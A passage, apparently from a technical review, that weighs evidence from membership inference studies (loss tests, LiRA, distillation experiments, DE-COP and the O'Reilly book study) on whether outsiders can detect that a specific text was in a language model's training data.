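The final traces of early and late documents were nevertheless about equally large. Training changes the weights less and less as the stage goes on, so early documents left a larger trace at first but had longer to lose it. This balance depends on the training schedule. Wei and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted test passages only during one part of the run. The finished model had not memorised the passages when all the insertions fell in the first quarter,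 but when they all fell in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model whose insertions were spread over the whole run.

Repetition has an even larger effect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average drop in loss grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 per token for one copy to 0.73 for 32. With the twin model as reference and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The percentages for repeated papers are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs or fewer, but the rise is far too steep to be due to chance.

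The kind of text also matters. Morris and colleagues found that texts with rare words took up the most memory, which makes sense because general knowledge of a language helps little in predicting them. A book's popularity seems to matter less in a small model. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books with many downloads and with few. Their 1-billion-parameter models memorised both about equally well, while their 8-billion-parameter models memorised the popular books slightly better.

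A novel with hundreds of copies on the web can leave a clear trace in a small model, while a report that appears once probably leaves almost none. A rights holder rarely knows how many copies a developer collected or how many it kept after removing duplicates.

### Why a large model can resist the test too

The worked example and older research both suggest that larger models should be easier to test. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested models from the GPT-Neo family, with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model the openings of training passages and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. With each tenfold increase in model size, the share of passages reproduced rose by 19 percentage points.

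Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so the researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The difference therefore came mostly from memorization. The absolute percentages are high because the researchers chose many passages that occurred often in the Pile.

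*Hubble* is a more recent, better controlled comparison. Wei and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same two corpora, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. Into some runs they inserted book passages, invented biographies and exam questions, choosing at random which texts to leave out and which to repeat up to 256 times. On the 500-billion-token corpus, the larger model memorised more on every task at the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. When they kept the model the same but trained it on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, memorisation grew more slowly with each added copy on nearly all tasks, an effect they call dilution.

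Both studies held the corpus constant while the model grew, so the larger models had less data per parameter. A model that is ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text has the same amount of data per parameter, so it loses that advantage. Even in the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model, which had about 60 training tokens per parameter, texts that appeared once in training were hard to detect.

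| Copies of a little-downloaded book's passage in training | AUROC of the loss test, 8-billion-parameter model, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

Small models and very large ones can both resist membership inference because both can have little capacity per training text. A small model has little capacity overall, and a developer can train a large model on so much data that its greater capacity makes little difference. The usual attacks already performed near chance on a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile.

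For the same reason, a small model trained on very little data is easy to test. Morris and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model had less than a tenth of the larger model's capacity, but it was trained on only 1.5 million short sequences, and the loss test reached an F1 of 98% on it.

Fine-tuning often creates this situation, because a company adapts an existing model to its own small collection of texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Its method checks whether fine-tuning mostly raised or lowered the probabilities of the tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong. The method's AUROC was 0.87 with 10,000 training texts, 0.80 with 50,000 and 0.72 with 250,000. The AUROC of the plain loss test fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The model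 was the same size throughout, so only the amount of data can explain the decline.

### Small models that learn from larger ones

Many small models learn from a larger model as well as from text. In *knowledge distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to each possible next token.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model picks up the passages its teacher has memorised along with the teacher's skills. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages and used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the small model in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced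 the next 50 exactly.

The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%, but the student predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary small model did. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. The gap was wider in the OLMo 2 family, where the rates were 8.9% for the teacher, 0.40% for the ordinary small model and 0.09% for the student. *From Teacher to Student* (2025) also reports less memorisation after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning.

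These experiments concern fine-tuning, but Borkar and colleagues ran an early version on pre-training data with a 2.8-billion-parameter student. The student made five passes over about a million examples and memorised 0.06% of them, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary model of that size.

The other two models had also memorised nearly all the passages that the 1.4-billion-parameter student memorised, and these shared passages tended to be repetitive and easy to compress. This is consistent with the finding that texts with rare words take up the most memory. A model can reproduce a repetitive passage after storing only a few bits about it, but it may store many bits about an unusual text and still be unable to recite it.

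For the same reason, a model's failure to recite a text does not prove that a membership test would fail. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference always succeeded more often than extraction, and in some cases it scored 0.97 on models from which they could extract nothing. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Borkar and colleagues found less recitation when they raised the temperature, which flattens the teacher's probabilities before they are passed to the student. But they note that Jagielski and colleagues reported in 2023 that students were less vulnerable to membership inference at lower temperatures. Distillation therefore probably weakens the loss test, but this has not been established.

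Distillation makes it harder to tell whose training data a membership test has detected. A developer can also train a student on text that the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did when it used its 671-billion-parameter R1 to teach models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. Borkar and colleagues found that this form of distillation passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. If the teacher trained on a novel that the student did not, a trace of the novel in the student would be evidence about the teacher's training data rather than the student's.

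### What a null result is worth

Suppose a publisher tests a 1-billion-parameter model for a text and the text is not flagged. Without a reference model, Banaei and colleagues caught at most 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 98.4/99, or 0.994, so it lowers a 50% chance of membership to 49.8%. With an exact twin of the model as the reference, which no outsider has, they caught 3.8% of members, and a negative result would lower the chance to 49.3%.

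A negative result is more informative if the publisher has reason to think the text was in the corpus many times. It is decent evidence against heavy repetition but almost none against a single copy. The twin comparison detected 79% of papers inserted eight times, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 for eight copies against none, and would lower a 50% probability of eight copies to 18%.

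Short, formulaic text is an exception. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for Stack Exchange posts, using non-members from the same site, the twin comparison detected 52% of the posts inserted once. A negative result would then lower the probability that a post was in the training data from 50% to 33%. With a separate threshold for full arXiv papers, the comparison detected only 5.5%.

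The same weakness limits what tests on a small model can show about a larger version. Companies often release a small version that outsiders can test in full and keep the large one behind an interface. Even if both trained on the same corpus, the small version could show no trace of a book that the large one had partly memorised. The null result that Rosenblat and colleagues got from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini is therefore weak evidence that the books they tested were missing from its training data, and even weaker evidence that they were missing from the larger GPT-4o's.

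## Very large training runs: what the strongest attacks achieve

Several papers before 2024 had reported AUROCs above 0.7 for membership inference on large language models. But when Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, most results were close to guessing. Their non-members were texts that the Pile's makers had held out of training. Four of the attacks were the loss test, Min-K%, the zlib correction and comparison with a reference model. The fifth, the *neighbourhood attack*, swaps a few words in the text for similar ones and measures how much lower the model's loss is on the original than on the altered copies.

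| Parameters | Loss test, whole Pile | Reference comparison, whole Pile | Reference comparison, Wikipedia | zlib correction, GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.656 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.504 | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.670 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.507 | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.717 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.571 | 0.684 |
| 12 billion | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.690 |

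Outside GitHub, no attack reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any model. The reference comparison was the best overall, but its AUROC of 0.558 on the largest model would be very weak evidence in a dispute. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of non-members would flag 7.5% of members. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise a 50% chance of membership to 60%.

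### Why one pass leaves so little

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that developers train models on an enormous number of texts, most of them about once. To test the effect of corpus size, the researchers attacked copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. They always drew the members from the latest 100 updates so that forgetting would not distort the comparison. The AUROC started near 0.5, rose quickly over the first few thousand updates, then declined slowly for the rest of the run. They interpret this to mean that a model overfits most easily when it has seen little text for its size, and generalises better as it sees more. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception and stayed near chance throughout.

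They also tested models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over parts of C4, a public collection of cleaned web text. The AUROC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes. Many earlier demonstrations of successful attacks had used models trained for more than ten passes.

A theorem in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* shows where the number of documents enters. Under some smoothness assumptions, the average loss gap between non-members and members satisfies

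$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(x_{\text{non-member}}) - \text{loss}(x_{\text{member}})\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2LN} - \varepsilon$$

Here $N$ is the number of training documents, $\sigma^2$ measures how strongly single documents still pull on the weights of the best possible model, $L$ bounds the curvature of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which training stopped short of the best fit to its own data. The first term arises because a finite sample of documents always differs a little from the population by chance, and a model can lower its training loss by fitting that difference. The difference shrinks as the sample grows, so with ten times as many documents the term is a tenth as large. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the gap. For a model that passes once over its corpus, $\varepsilon$ may well exceed the first term, and the theorem then guarantees no gap.

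The other explanation is that members and non-members overlap. Held-out PubMed Central articles shared 41.0% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, FreeLaw court documents 62.3% and GitHub code 76.9%. The model has therefore trained on pieces of many texts that count as non-members. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUROC of Min-K% on PubMed Central rose from 0.512 to 0.792, and the AUROC of the zlib correction on GitHub rose from 0.690 to 0.908.

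That retest is weaker support than it seems, because the filter creates a distribution shift. Overlap also doesn't predict which kinds of text are hard to test. GitHub has the most overlap and the highest AUROCs, while a collection of mathematics problems with 72.8% overlap has AUROCs of about 0.5.

Part of the GitHub exception may come from how the held-out set was cleaned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that removing duplicates separately from each side of a split changes what each side contains. If two near-identical files are in the training set, one is removed, but two in the held-out set both remain if that set is compared only with the training data. This is likely to matter for code because programmers often copy files, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the 0.69.

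Near-copies also cause false negatives. Duan and colleagues replaced one token of each member with a random token and ran the reference comparison at a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary non-members. It flagged fewer than 1% of the altered members. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged 4.0% of the arXiv texts and 8.2% of the Wikipedia texts, both below the 10% rate for ordinary non-members. A publisher who tests a slightly different edition from the one the developer collected could easily get a negative result for a book that was in the corpus.

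### Were the attacks simply too weak?

None of these five attacks estimates what the model's loss on a given text would be with and without training on it. LiRA does, and it had worked far better than the loss test on image classifiers. A defender of membership inference could therefore reasonably blame the near-chance results on methods that use little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the final version of their study with more than 4,000 trained models.

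They started with a pool of C4 texts twice the size of the intended training set. They trained each of 128 reference models on a random half of the pool, so each text was in the training data of about 64 models and missing from the rest. They trained the target in the same way and computed the usual LiRA ratio, which is the height of the "with" curve at the target's loss divided by the height of the "without" curve there. They set the threshold on this ratio using texts that the target had not trained on.

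Suppose the "without" losses for one text average 3.00 and the "with" losses average 2.96, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target's loss is 2.92, the "with" curve is about 2.6 times as high as the "without" curve, which is mild evidence of membership. If the target's loss is 3.05, the ratio is about 0.33, which is evidence against membership. Training on the text lowered its average loss by only 0.8 standard deviations here. If the shift were the same size for every text, LiRA would have an AUROC of 0.71.

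The real results were slightly worse than that. Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUROC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
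| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So the reply is partly right. At 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA clearly beats chance, while the capacity formula for small models predicts that the plain loss test does no better than chance. But LiRA's AUROC stays below 0.7 even when the attacker knows the training recipe, can sample from the same data and can train 128 extra models. At a false-positive rate of 5%, and with the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.699 gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 3.6.

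Training more reference models would hardly change this. For the 140-million-parameter model, increasing the number of reference models trained on each text from 8 to 64 raised the AUROC by 7.6%, and increasing it from 128 to 256 raised the AUROC by 0.2%. Another method, RMIA, did better with 4 to 16 such models, but its AUROC levelled off at about 0.66.

The table shows no clear trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues suspect this is due to random differences between training runs, and note that other rules for choosing the amount of data might give a smoother curve. Training settings also matter. In a separate experiment with a substantially different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, LiRA reached only 0.573 after one pass on the same size of model and dataset that had given 0.678.

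The researchers got AUROCs well above 0.7 only under unusual training conditions. When they trained the 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, although the number of training tokens was the same. Ten passes over the full dataset raised the AUROC for the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. When they trained the same architecture on only about 500,000 texts, the AUROC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was essentially perfect by the thirteenth pass.

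Training on less data does not always make the attack stronger when the model makes only one pass. Among the 140-million-parameter models, the AUROC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and fell below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets. Duan and colleagues saw a similar rise and decline during a single training run, and they attributed the low scores at the start to the model still predicting everything badly.

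### Verdicts that change with the training run

An attack can score above chance on average while its verdicts on single texts are very unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained the 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set their order. They attacked every copy with the same set of reference models. The training set was about a thirtieth of the normal size for this model, which favours the attack. The AUROC was steady across the copies at 0.752, give or take 0.007.

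For each text they then computed a *flip rate*, the chance that two of these copies lead to opposite verdicts. If a share $\theta$ of the copies lead to the verdict "member", the flip rate is

$$2\,\theta\,(1-\theta)$$

which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. They called a text's verdict a coin flip if a standard statistical test could not distinguish $\theta$ from one half. With 127 copies, that means between 52 and 75 verdicts of "member".

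At a threshold that flagged 2% of non-members, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were coin flips by this definition, and 39.8% of members had flip rates of at least 0.4. Among the members correctly flagged at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% were still coin flips, and 42% had flip rates of at least 0.4. Hayes and colleagues regard a correct verdict on those texts as "a lucky draw" rather than reproducible evidence.

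An unstable positive result can still be useful evidence. If the test flags a text for half of the models trained on it and only 1% of the models trained without it, a positive has a likelihood ratio of 50. But the 2% false positive rate in this experiment is an average over all non-members, and the rate for one text can be much higher. Hayes and colleagues show a member whose "with" and "without" curves overlap heavily, so the test would probably flag it fairly often for models trained without it too. For such a text, using the average rate makes a positive look like much stronger evidence than it is.

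Even the highest scores are unreliable evidence of membership. In an experiment on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were in the training data. The pool held equal numbers of members and non-members, so a score in the top 1,000 had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

A rights holder who tests a released model sees the result of only one training run. Part of the variation between runs probably comes from the order of the data, since texts used late in training were easier to detect. An outsider cannot find out when in the run the developer used a particular book.

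### A cleaner test of the cheap attacks

Most researchers cannot run LiRA, so attacks that need less compute still matter, and Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test for them. Some open developers publish both the shuffled order of their training data and copies of the model saved during training. For each saved copy, the texts that come before it in the shuffled order are members and the texts that come after it are non-members. Because the order is random, the two groups should not differ systematically in any other way.

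They applied this to Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, saved near the end of their first pass, and to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, saved 88% of the way through its first pass. Blind baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as they should on a clean split. The attacks included the loss test, Min-K%, the zlib correction and three newer methods:

- Min-K%++ rescales each token's score by the spread of the model's predictions at that position.
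- ReCaLL measures how the text's probability changes when the tester puts other, unseen text in front of it.
- MoPe adds small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the loss changes.

AUROCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513 on Pythia and from 0.490 to 0.521 on OLMo, where ReCaLL scored highest. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, so none differs reliably from 0.5. Only MoPe on the smallest Pythia model stood out, identifying 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the effect faded on larger models.

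With 1,000 texts in each group, the benchmark is too small to detect an advantage of one or two points, so its result does not contradict the 0.513 that Duan and colleagues found for the loss test on the largest Pythia model. The result is harder to reconcile with OLMo-Detect, where perplexity averaged 0.65. The two benchmarks cover different models and stages of training, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that OLMo-Detect matches its groups only on measured features, while a random order also balances unmeasured ones.

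Researchers continue to publish detectors with better scores. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* proposes one that subtracts a multiple of the model's *entropy*, its uncertainty over all possible next tokens, from the loss. This is sensible because a low loss is weak evidence of membership where the model was nearly certain what came next, and stronger evidence where it was unsure. The paper reports average AUROC gains of up to 3.5% over earlier methods. Its main comparison uses WikiMIA, which has a known date problem, and StackMIAsub, so a run on the shuffled splits would be more informative.

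### The average text and the exceptional one

Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, give the best case for expecting attacks to work better on large models. They argue that a single test set cannot represent a huge corpus, so they ran up to 5,760 experiments for each attack, varying the kind of text, its length, how they cut it and the size of the model. They tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models of up to 13 billion. Most AUROCs were again between 0.50 and 0.52, but the results improved with model size, especially between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters for Pythia and between 1 and 7 billion for OLMo.

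Min-K%++ exceeded 0.55 in 11 experiments on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 94 on the 2.8-billion model and 173 on the 12-billion model. ReCaLL achieved the highest single results, 0.81 on Pythia and 0.92 on OLMo. Different attacks succeeded in different settings, with little overlap between some of them.

Some of these successes are surely noise. Chen and colleagues allowed groups as small as 100 texts, and with groups of that size a test no better than chance would exceed 0.55 about one time in nine. Noise does not explain why Min-K%++ succeeded so much more often on the larger models, but it does mean that a claimant who tries many attacks on many samples and reports the best result would often get an impressive result for a text that was not in the training data. The threshold that best separated members from non-members also varied with the model's size and the kind of text,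 so a threshold tuned on one open model won't necessarily work on another.

Attack success also rose with model size in the other studies that held the corpus fixed, including the *Hubble* experiments on inserted passages. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA identified a larger share of members as model size increased, at every false-positive rate they tried. The trend disappeared only when they trained larger models on more data.

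An attack can score near chance on average even if a few texts are very exposed. Suppose a test always detects 1% of members, because they occur hundreds of times in the corpus, and does no better than chance on the other 99%. Its AUROC would be 0.505, which the clean-split benchmark could not distinguish from 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would detect about 2% of members. Most of the published detection rates are lower than that, but each comes from only 1,000 members. If 5% of members were this exposed, the benchmark would probably have shown it.

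Repetition does the most to make a training text detectable, as the experiments with inserted documents showed. Hayes and colleagues found that the most detectable members tended to be longer, appear later in training and contain more distinctive words. Chen and colleagues also got better results on longer texts. In the most extreme cases, books occur so often online that researchers have extracted passages of them from open models, which is a different and stronger kind of evidence than membership inference.

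It is unclear how much removing duplicates weakens these attacks. Duan and colleagues found lower AUROCs for Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. In the LiRA experiments, removing about 4% of C4 as duplicates lowered the AUROC only from 0.683 to 0.680. Both figures are averages, though, and deduplication matters most for the few texts with many copies.

For a single blog post or report that the developer probably collected once, the averages are a reasonable guide, and they imply that either a positive or a negative result would be weak evidence. But for a widely copied poem, the low averages are no reason to dismiss a positive result, provided the claimant can show that the test would rarely flag such a poem if the model had not been trained on it.

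### What nobody has measured

The largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked had about a billion parameters. The same attack on Llama 3.1 405B with 128 reference models would take about 3.9 billion GPU hours, since each training run takes 30.84 million. That would occupy a cluster of a million GPUs for more than five months. An outsider would also lack the training data.

Testers can use less compute to estimate how exposed a model is. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Krčo and colleagues predict how well LiRA would do against a model from the spread of the model's losses on training text and on unseen text. A developer could use this to check its own model, but the method needs text already known to be in the training data. It also estimates the exposure of the model as a whole, so a novelist couldn't use it to find out whether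 a particular novel was in the training data.

No one outside the developers knows how well LiRA would work on a frontier model, and extrapolating from the small models could overestimate or underestimate it. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets 214 tokens per parameter, about ten times the ratio in the LiRA experiments, which suggests a weaker membership signal for the average text. But larger models memorize repeated passages after fewer copies. LiRA might still succeed on such a model when a loss test fails, and it might do better at a hundred billion parameters than it did at one billion.

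Chen and colleagues suggest that training texts may become easier to detect as models grow, then harder again. Small models fit too few of their training texts for those texts to stand out. Larger models fit more of them, but a very strong model might predict unseen text so well that its training texts stand out less.

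## Capable models: recognising text they were never trained on

A rights holder usually can't see a commercial model's probabilities, and so can only run tests that use its written answers. The best known is DE-COP, which asks a model to pick an original passage from among machine-written paraphrases. A model that trained on the book should do well at this, but so should any model that is good at telling an author's prose from a machine's.

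### How DE-COP works

In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) take a passage from a book, typically about 128 tokens long, and have a language model write three paraphrases of it. They then show the model under test all four versions, labelled A to D, name the book and its author, and ask which version is verbatim. The model answers with a single letter. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

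Language models tend to favour certain letters regardless of what the options contain. Four versions can appear in 24 orders, so the tester asks the question once for each order and records the share of correct answers as the passage's guess rate. A model that always answered "A" would score 25%, because the original is in first place in 6 of the 24 orders. The tester then averages the guess rates of all the passages from a book. Testing 30 passages takes 720 questions.

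The average means little unless the tester knows how well the model does on books it was not trained on. The tester therefore runs the same procedure on books published after the model's training cutoff. The model's average score on these books is its *baseline recognition rate*. If the model scores well above this baseline on an older book, the tester treats that book as a probable member of the training data.

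Duarte and colleagues tried this on 165 books, some published in 2021 or earlier and the others in 2023 or later. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97 on four open models and 0.86 on GPT-3, where the cost limited them to 70 books. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for Min-K%. An older test, which compares a passage's perplexity with that of its lower-case version, averaged 0.90, so DE-COP's lead over the best alternative was small. Ninety of the books came from BookMIA, where a blind baseline does well, so some of DE-COP's success could come from differences between older and newer books.

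To check whether the older passages were just easier, the researchers gave 50 questions to ten people, who chose correctly 34% of the time on average and did better on the newer books than on the older ones. Duarte and colleagues concluded that the models' high accuracy must come from training. That conclusion assumes that a model not trained on a book is no better at the task than a person who may not have read it.

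One of their example questions shows how a model could answer correctly without having trained on the book. The original passage, from *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, has about 120 words, and the three paraphrases have between 84 and 94. The original spells out "eleven" and "ten", while the paraphrases all use numerals. A reader who had never heard of Harry Potter could pick the odd one out. People's low scores suggest that most questions were harder than this, but a language model may detect much subtler patterns in machine-written prose.

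The choice of paraphrasing model also affects the result. Claude 2.1 had an AUROC of 0.95 when an earlier version of Claude wrote the paraphrases and 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote them. Duarte and colleagues suspect that a model is slightly better at recognising text it has written.

### The O'Reilly study

Rosenblat and colleagues (2025) used DE-COP to test OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from the publisher O'Reilly Media, divided into 13,962 paragraphs. Part of each book was free to read online and the rest was behind a paywall. The researchers compared books published before each model's cutoff with books published after it.

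| Model | Baseline recognition rate | AUROC on paywalled text, by book |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o's result is the striking one, since the other two models were close to guessing.

The estimate for GPT-4o is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.96. It comes from 24 of the books, and only five books in the study came out after the cutoff. Each of those five accounts for a fifth of the comparisons behind the AUROC, so replacing one could change the score by as much as 0.2.

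Five books are also far too few to measure a false-positive rate. If the researchers set a threshold that none of the five exceeded, the true false-positive rate could still be 45%, because a test with that rate would flag none of five unseen books about one time in twenty. If the test caught 60% of members, the likelihood ratio of a positive result could then be as low as 1.3.

Parts of two of the five books were available before publication. If OpenAI collected those parts, GPT-4o may have recognised the two books partly from memory. That would make the AUROC too low, because the "unseen" books would score more like members. It would also make the baseline of 0.78 too high.

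When Rosenblat and colleagues scored single paragraphs instead of whole books, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.64. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a positive result at a 5% false-positive rate would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The higher AUROC for books is partly a legitimate gain, because averaging over about 400 paragraphs per book largely cancels out lucky and unlucky answers. But averaging can't remove the effect of anything the paragraphs share, such as the book's age, subject or style.

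*Did OpenAI train on copyrighted book content?* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's announcement of its own study, reports a book-level AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.64 on the free parts of the books and 0.82 on the paywalled parts. The group had expected the opposite, because free text is easier to collect and more often repeated online. It took the result as a sign of how valuable paywalled text is to developers. But the interval for the paywalled text includes 0.64, so the difference could also be due to chance.

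The researchers also repeated the analysis with a placebo cutoff, shuffled the labels, and checked whether the choice of paraphrasing model mattered. None of these checks can rule out a shift at the real cutoff, such as newer books about software the model has no information on.

One of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher whose books they tested, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. That is a reason to want a replication by someone else, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The wording of the claims has also changed. The April 2025 announcement answered the question in its title by saying that OpenAI "likely did". In the original abstract, Rosenblat and colleagues said they aimed to investigate whether the models "were trained on copyrighted content without consent". The latest version is more cautious, which is appropriate because the test measures only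 recognition. Showing that a model was trained on the text without consent also requires ruling out other reasons for recognising the text and finding out how the developer obtained it.

### A rising baseline

On books they could not have trained on, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, while GPT-4o picked it 78% of the time. Duarte and colleagues had measured a lower rate, 72%, for ChatGPT on well-known older books and took it as a sign of training. The two studies used different books, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a high recognition rate alone is no evidence of membership.

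A higher baseline does not necessarily lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the unseen books have guess rates around 0.30 and the members around 0.40. If a more capable model scores 0.40 higher on every book, the rates rise to around 0.70 and 0.80, but the order of the books stays the same, and so does the AUROC. This is how GPT-4o could have both the highest baseline and the highest AUROC.

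Another test that needs only text output shows a similar pattern. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) hide words that are hard to guess from the rest of a passage, such as the name of a minor character, and ask the model to fill them in one at a time. They flag the passage if the model restores at least two. In one version of the test, which used words that a small model ranked as unlikely, GPT-3.5 restored at least two words in 10.5% of passages from older books. The paper's precision figures imply that it also did so in about 4% of passages from books published after its cutoff. For GPT-4, the shares were 64% and about 13%.

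GPT-4 was therefore more than three times as likely to pass the test on a book it could not have trained on. But its success rate on the older books grew by an even larger factor, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result rose from about 2.8 to about 4.8. Part of that ratio may come from the books' dates, since these passages also came from BookMIA.

Ravichander and colleagues can remove some words that a model could guess without having memorised them, by first checking whether smaller models guess them. On New York Times articles cited in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, this raised the precision of the GPT-4 test from 65% to 70%, but the share of articles it caught fell from 44% to 14%. A much stronger model may also guess words that the smaller models miss, without having memorised them.

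### The ceiling

A model can't recognise more than 100% of passages, so the baseline cannot keep rising without squeezing the members against that limit. Memory can only help with passages that the model would otherwise have got wrong. If the baseline is $b$ and training fixes a share $m$ of those errors, the recognition rate for members is

$$b + m\,(1-b)$$

and the gap between members and non-members is $m(1-b)$, which shrinks to zero as $b$ approaches 1.

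The table below shows this for an invented case in which training fixes one error in five and the tester asks about 100 passages per book. For simplicity, each passage gives one right or wrong answer, and scores differ among members, or among non-members, only by chance.

| Baseline recognition rate | Recognition rate for members | Gap | AUROC by book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
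| 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Real books also differ in how easy they are to recognise, so real AUROCs would be lower. But a larger model might remember more, which would raise $m$ and offset some of the decline. This may have happened with GPT-4o, if its result reflects training.

Rosenblat and colleagues put the method's limit at a recognition rate of about 96%, but they do not show how they derived it. The figure may come from the 24 orderings, since 23 correct answers out of 24, the highest score below perfect, is 95.8%. In the invented case there is no sharp limit, and the test loses much of its power well before 96%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the baseline for today's strongest models is probably higher. Anyone using DE-COP on one of them should first measure that model's baseline.

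The baseline also limits how much a claimant can learn from one correct answer. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer is at most 1 divided by the baseline, which it reaches only if training on a passage guarantees that the model will recognise it. The maximum is 3.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would raise a 50% chance of membership to 76%, and 1.3 for GPT-4o, which would raise it to only 56%. Testing more passages adds evidence, but less than if the results were independent, because a model that easily recognises one paragraph of a book will often easily recognise the next.

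### Asking the model to continue the text

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) test for membership without using paraphrases. They give the model the first half of a text, ask it to continue as closely to the original as possible, and collect 50 or 100 different continuations. For each continuation, they calculate how much of the real second half is covered by *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) of at least a chosen length that also occur in the continuation. The membership score is the highest coverage among the continuations. They use the maximum because a model that did not train on a text will rarely reproduce long stretches of it by chance.

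Hallinan and colleagues report that newer models such as GPT-4o are more robust to membership inference, and suggest that this reflects a trend towards better privacy protection. Greater robustness would be hard to reconcile with the O'Reilly study, where GPT-4o was the only model with a clear result. But Hallinan and colleagues' scores for newer models depend heavily on the comparison set.

| Model | AUROC, different articles (WikiMIA-24) | AUROC, old and new versions of the same articles |
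|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, three versions | 0.65–0.68 | 0.58–0.64 |
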